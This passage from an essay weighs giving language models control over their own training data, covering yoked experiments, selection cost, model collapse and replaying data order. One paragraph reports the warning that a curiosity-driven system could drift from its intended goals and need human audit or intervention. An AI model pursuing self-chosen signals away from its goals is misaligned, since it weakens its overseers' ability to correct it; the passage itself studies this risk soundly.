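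That objection seems right, but he would treat a difference between the two machines' behaviour as evidence that the choices come from within. A machine that picked its texts at random would also differ from the controlled one. The yoked design is a better test because it shows whether the choices help the machine that made them more than they help another machine.

Kalaitzidis also argues that System B's ability to look around amounts to selecting from a stream whose contents are fixed beforehand. This applies even more strongly to language models, because a model that picked all its own training batches would still be choosing from pages that engineers had collected and filtered. He adds that real autonomy might require System M to revise its own rules. Dupoux and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a fixed System M could still support learning from teachers and from imagination,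 much as people acquire new ways of studying at school. Neither side has experimental evidence on this question.

### Objections to giving the learner more control

Outsourcing has produced capable AI systems without a System M, but this is only limited evidence against the proposal by Dupoux and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems rerun the analysis behind published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the best systems had practically solved the test. However, these systems learned partly from their own attempts during post-training, so their success doesn't show that a fixed corpus is enough. Such tests also measure what a finished model can do, whereas the proposal is mainly about learning from new situations after release.

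A stronger objection in pre-training is the extra computing that selection requires. Shuffling takes almost none, while a model that selects its data has to evaluate text that it won't train on. A child, by contrast, can take in only a small part of what surrounds her, so she has to select, and turning her head takes little effort. A developer with enough computing to train on almost every good page may gain little from deciding which to use first. Selection should become more useful as the amount of available text grows relative to the available computing, or when each example takes a lot of time or money to collect, as with robots and laboratory experiments.

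A learner that chooses its own training data may also choose badly. As the lottery digits show, a rule based on surprise can waste training on noise, and in *R-Zero* a model can go on practising wrong answers. The learner's choices may also become too narrow. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each of a series of models on text from the one before, and rare kinds of content disappeared first. Keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Designers can build in similar protection by limiting the learner's control, as with the minimum share for each source in online mixing or the penalty in *DAiSy* for selecting redundant texts.

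Dupoux and colleagues note that animals follow internal signals such as pleasure, which usually serve them well but can lead to addiction. They warn that a machine that followed curiosity or prediction error could go wrong in a similar way. They also say that the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended goals. They suggest that people may need ways to audit, restrict or intervene in System M.

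A practical advantage of a fixed order is that engineers who have the seed and the data know it before training starts and can repeat any stretch of it. If the order depends on the model's losses, they can't know it beforehand, and two runs with slightly different settings will soon train on different texts. That makes it harder to tell what caused any difference between the runs.

Engineers could still record the order as it happened. The 5.5 trillion tokens of the larger Olmo 3 run make about 670 million sequences, and a list of their ID numbers would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. With this list, they could look up what the model had read and when. They could also give the same texts in the same order to a second model with different starting parameters, which is the yoked experiment that is hard to do with infants.
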